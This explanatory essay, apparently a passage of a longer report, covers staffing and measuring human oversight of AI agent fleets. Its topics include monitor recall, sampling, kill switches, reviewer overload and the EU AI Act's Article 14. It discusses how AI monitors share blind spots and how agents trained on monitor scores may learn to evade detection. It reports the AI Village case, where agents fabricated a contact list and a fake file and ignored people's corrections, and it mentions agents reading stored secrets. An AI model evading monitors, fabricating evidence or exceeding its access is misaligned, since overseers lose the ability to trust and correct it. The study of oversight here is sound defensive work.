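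It could instead try to improve the oversight, which would then have to stop 99.3 percent of harmful actions. A perfect monitor would not be enough, because people would still mishandle 15 of those actions a month. The monitor and the people would each have to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time.

The assumption that people stop 90 percent of what the monitor flags is generous. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and at that rate 4.4 harmful actions a day would get through. The volunteers with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 76 percent of unsafe requests, which would let through 1.6 a day. Neither group was overseeing a fleet of agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks, so a company would have to measure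 its own staff's refusal rate.

### What fewer false alarms save

A false alarm rate of 0.05 percent would cut the alerts to about 250 a day and the review time to 8.5 hours. Two people could do the review instead of 14, and one alert in 57 would be real instead of one in 557.

The easiest way to get there is to make the monitor less sensitive, but that usually lowers recall. If recall fell from 90 to 80 percent, 1.4 harmful actions a day would get through instead of 0.95. The company would need 12 fewer people a day, but 13 or 14 more harmful actions would get through each month. A better monitor could avoid this trade, and saving 12 salaries gives a company good reason to pay for one.

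Suppose a reviewer costs $50 an hour and works eight paid hours a day. Fourteen reviewers then cost $5,600 a day, or $5.60 per agent. An agent whose daily work is worth less than that after computing costs loses money. With two reviewers, the cost is 80 cents per agent.

The remaining harm also costs money. If each harmful action costs $10,000, a fleet without oversight loses $50 per agent per day. Oversight reduces this loss to $9.50 but adds $5.60 for the reviewers, so an agent that earns $20 a day would leave a profit of $4.90. If the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, the harm alone would cost about $44 per agent per day, and the company should not run the fleet.

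When mistakes are cheap, the same arithmetic can show that review costs more than it saves. The team prevents about four harmful actions a day, so it pays for itself only if each would have cost more than about $1,400. A company could reasonably let its agents misfile some invoices and correct them later. That reasoning doesn't apply to injuries, or to damage to someone else, as happened with Hugging Face.

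### How many actions a team must check

All of this assumes that the company knows how often its agents cause harm, which it can estimate by checking a random sample of actions. If the true rate of harmful actions is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sample of 30,000, that chance is just under 5 percent, so a team that finds no harmful actions in 30,000 can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 is too small to support that claim, because the team would have a 37 percent chance of finding no harmful actions even if the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000.

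To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions are harmful, the team needs a sample of about 30,000 actions with no harmful ones. As a rule of thumb, this sample size is three divided by the rate. If the sample contains one harmful action, the team needs about 47,000 actions to make the same claim.

Checking 30,000 actions at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires checking ten times as many actions. To confirm the rate of 1 in 2.85 million, the team would need a clean sample of about 8.5 million actions. Reading it would take 14 people more than nine years, with no time left for alerts. These figures assume that reviewers notice every harmful action. If they notice only half, the sample must be twice as large.

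Random sampling is even less useful for measuring what the monitor misses. In the example, only one unflagged action in a million is harmful. A team that spent 33 staff hours a day reading 1,000 unflagged actions would, on average, find one harmful action in nearly three years.

Planting harmful actions takes much less work. If the monitor catches all 29 of 29 planted actions, the team can be 95 percent confident that its recall for that kind of action is above 90 percent. To show recall above 99 percent with the same confidence, it must catch all 299 of 299. But a team can plant only the kinds of harm it has thought of, so it still needs some random sampling, which has a fair chance of revealing an unexpected problem if the problem is common.

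### Why shared causes break the sums

The calculations treat each action as independent of the others. If that were true, a fleet with an average of five harmful actions a day would have a day with more than 15 about once in 40 years.

But suppose the agents behave perfectly on 99 days in 100, and on the hundredth a faulty update causes 500 harmful actions. The average is still five a day. Since all 500 come from the same mistake, the monitor may well catch either all of them or none. Recall of 90 percent could then mean that it catches all 500 on nine bad days out of ten and none on the tenth.

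Sampling has the same problem. A sample of 30,000 actions spread over 30 days has a 74 percent chance of missing every bad day. That chance depends on the number of days sampled, not the number of actions, and the team would have to sample for 299 days to be 95 percent sure of including a bad one.

Agents that seem safe individually can also cause harm together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that such failures often need time to develop and spread, so tests of single agents will not reveal them. They recommend testing the whole system in realistic conditions, starting with a few agents and a narrow range of actions. This is expensive because the number of possible situations grows very fast with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results. They acknowledge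 that existing tests are therefore much simpler than real deployments.

### When stepping in by exception is safe

In the example, people stop 90 percent of the harmful actions that the monitor flags. They can do this only if detecting the problem, reaching a free reviewer, making a decision and carrying it out together take less time than the harm takes to occur.

A human often can't step in fast enough to stop a delivery drone from colliding with something, so the drone has to avoid collisions by itself. OpenAI's staff had enough time to step in during July, but nobody was watching.

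In software, a monitor can avoid the time limit by holding a flagged action until someone has reviewed it. In the example, each agent would have two or three actions held per day. The queueing formula used for Waymo's assistants gives an average wait of about half a minute with five reviewers on duty and nearly three minutes with four, so each agent would lose little time. Holding actions doesn't help if the monitor fails to flag a harmful one, and a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look innocent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore proposes that the agents' coordinating software should also be able to call for human review, for instance when it detects rising costs or an unusual pattern across the group.

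**A fallback for many agents at once.** Waiting at a dark junction was a tolerable fallback for one Waymo car but not for hundreds. An operator should therefore test the fallback on the whole fleet, in simulation if necessary. Pausing 1,000 programs is usually safer than stopping 1,000 cars, but it can still do damage if some are halfway through moving records between databases, or if customers depend on them for something urgent.

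Foster recommends that agents prefer reversible actions when they are uncertain and require a stronger justification for irreversible ones. This also reduces the staff needed. Suppose that 95 percent of the fleet's actions are easy to undo, so the team lets them run and checks some of them later. The monitor then has to screen only 25,000 actions a day and can be far more sensitive. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, missed far fewer harmful actions than both stages together but wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. At that rate, screening 25,000 actions would produce about 2,125 false alarms, which 12 people could review. There would probably be more false alarms than this, because irreversible actions tend to look riskier.

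It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. Reading a secret can't be undone, though it looks safe because it changes nothing in the file. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, which the company can only replace.

**Capacity for a surge.** Working six hours each, the team of 14 can review 2,520 alerts a day, about 15 more than it expects. If a faulty update raised the share of flagged actions from 0.5 to 5 percent, the company would need 139 people to review them. No company would keep that many in reserve, but it could pause nine agents in ten and return to the usual workload within minutes. Waymo couldn't pause its cars this way during the blackout, because they still had to drive home. A fleet that can't be paused needs another way to cut requests, such as one decision that covers a whole region.

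**Authority to stop the fleet.** Someone on duty must have a tool that can stop every agent and the authority to use it without asking permission. OpenAI had no such tool in July. Stopping the fleet is harder when agents start other agents. Reid and colleagues describe how a supervising agent can stop while the ones it started keep running unseen. They recommend passing the stop signal down to all of those agents, making every agent expire after a set time, and limiting how many can run at once.

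People with the authority to stop a fleet may still hesitate, as Waymo's managers did during the blackout. A rule agreed in advance makes the decision easier. For example, if 1,000 agents earn $20 a day each, pausing them all for an hour costs about $830. If a harmful action costs $10,000, the pause is worthwhile when it has more than about an 8 percent chance of preventing one. Staff following that rule would often pause the fleet over false alarms, and they should not be blamed for it.

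**Practised staff.** In the example, each reviewer sees a real harmful action about once every three days. If the agents became so safe that only one harmful action a month reached the team, each reviewer would see one about every three months, among some 16,000 false alarms. Bainbridge's irony applies, because safer agents give reviewers less practice. Planting one test case among every 50 alerts would give each reviewer three or four test cases a day, which would take about seven minutes to review.

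Practice at reviewing may not be enough, because reviewers also need to know the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too much on AI when a task lies slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of the decisions for people to make. This would keep their skills fresh and provide examples to compare the agents against.

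### AI monitors and their shared blind spots

People cannot screen 500,000 actions a day, so the monitor will usually be another AI model. Adding a second AI monitor could improve recall. If each misses 10 percent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 1 percent escape both.

The two monitors' mistakes are probably related, because developers train many models on similar data and the monitors may read the same misleading records. If the second monitor also misses half of what the first one misses, 5 percent of harmful actions escape both. In the example, adding the second monitor would reduce the harmful actions that get through from 0.95 a day to 0.73. If the mistakes were unrelated, the number would fall to 0.55. The second monitor could also double the false alarms and require up to 14 more people. The company could cut the false alarms by sending a case to a person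 only when both monitors flag it, but a miss by either one would then let a harmful action through.

An experiment called the AI Village shows that models from different companies can accept the same false evidence. In mid-2025, four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event together. According to Reid and colleagues, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

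These agents were doing a task, not monitoring one another, so the episode is only indirect evidence about monitors. But a monitor that had read the same shared folder could have made the same mistake. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have helped more than adding another model. Monitors should also give their verdicts without seeing each other's. Reid and colleagues recommend such blind voting for groups of agents because an agent that sees the majority's answer tends to adopt it.

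If developers train an agent on a monitor's scores, the agent may learn to avoid detection while still causing harm. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the scores of safety monitors out of the training signal. This preserves the monitors' value as a check, but developers give up a convenient way to make the agents behave better.

A team can measure how much two monitors overlap by planting the same harmful actions for both. If the first misses ten out of 100, the team can check how many of those ten the second catches. Ten is too few for a reliable answer, which would take several hundred planted actions. A person or a simple fixed rule may add more than a second model, because each is likely to make different mistakes. For example, a sandbox that blocks all internet access does so regardless of why an agent requests it.

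### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. It includes over-trust and approval fatigue, and reviewers may eventually stop engaging with the work. They point out that this can go on for a long time before a harmful action gets through and reveals it.

Overload is hard to see when reviewers respond by spending less time on each alert. Suppose a new version of the agents doubles the false alarms to 5,000 a day, and the team has no spare staff. If the reviewers keep taking two minutes per alert, a backlog grows and their manager notices. If they cut the time to one minute, the queue looks normal and every alert gets an answer. The manager could then detect the change only from the time spent per alert or the results of planted tests.

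Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The team would track how long alerts wait, how long reviewers spend on them, how often reviewers overrule the agents and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. This recommendation is stricter than the alarm targets for refineries, which measure the load but do not automatically reduce it. It also fits Turan's model of a tiring reviewer.

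The report includes no numbers for these limits and no tests of them. A team could find its own limits by giving reviewers the same set of past cases twice, once with plenty of time and once at the normal pace. The cases they get right only with plenty of time show how many mistakes the workload causes. If reviewers miss as much with plenty of time, as most of Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, lowering the load won't help, and the team needs clearer alerts or better training.

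### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law that requires human oversight of AI. Its rules on oversight apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the law as amended in July 2026, states that people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The system's provider has to make it possible for them to:

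- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of trouble
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state"

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but sets no ratio of people to agents. The law specifies a number of people in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

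Such flexibility is sensible, because a ratio that suits one fleet would be wrong for another. But it also means a company can provide a stop button and a trained supervisor and still give that supervisor far too many agents. A regulator could argue that oversight under such a load is not effective, but to prove it would need figures on the supervisor's workload and on how many planted errors the supervisor catches.

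Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the listed powers will work for agents. An automatic emergency switch requires someone to specify the dangerous events in advance, which is often impossible when agents meet new situations. Reversing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state, and for some actions none exists. The first objection is weaker against a button that a person presses, since that person can react to unforeseen events if they notice them in time.

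Gardhouse and colleagues make a more serious criticism of how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must design the system for oversight and tell the company that uses it which measures to take. The user company must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if risks appear. But they argue that the Act does not clearly oblige the user company to carry out the provider's oversight measures. This gap matters because the user company decides how many agents to run and how many people to put on duty.

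Many fleets will also fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists these uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. A thousand coding agents would not be covered automatically, although they could do considerable damage.

The requirements do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Neither date depends on when the technical standards are ready. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the standard for accuracy describes how to measure it but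 sets no minimum, so companies should not expect the standards to specify how many people to hire.

A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies often replace the model behind an agent within months, so the reach of Article 14 may depend on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change.
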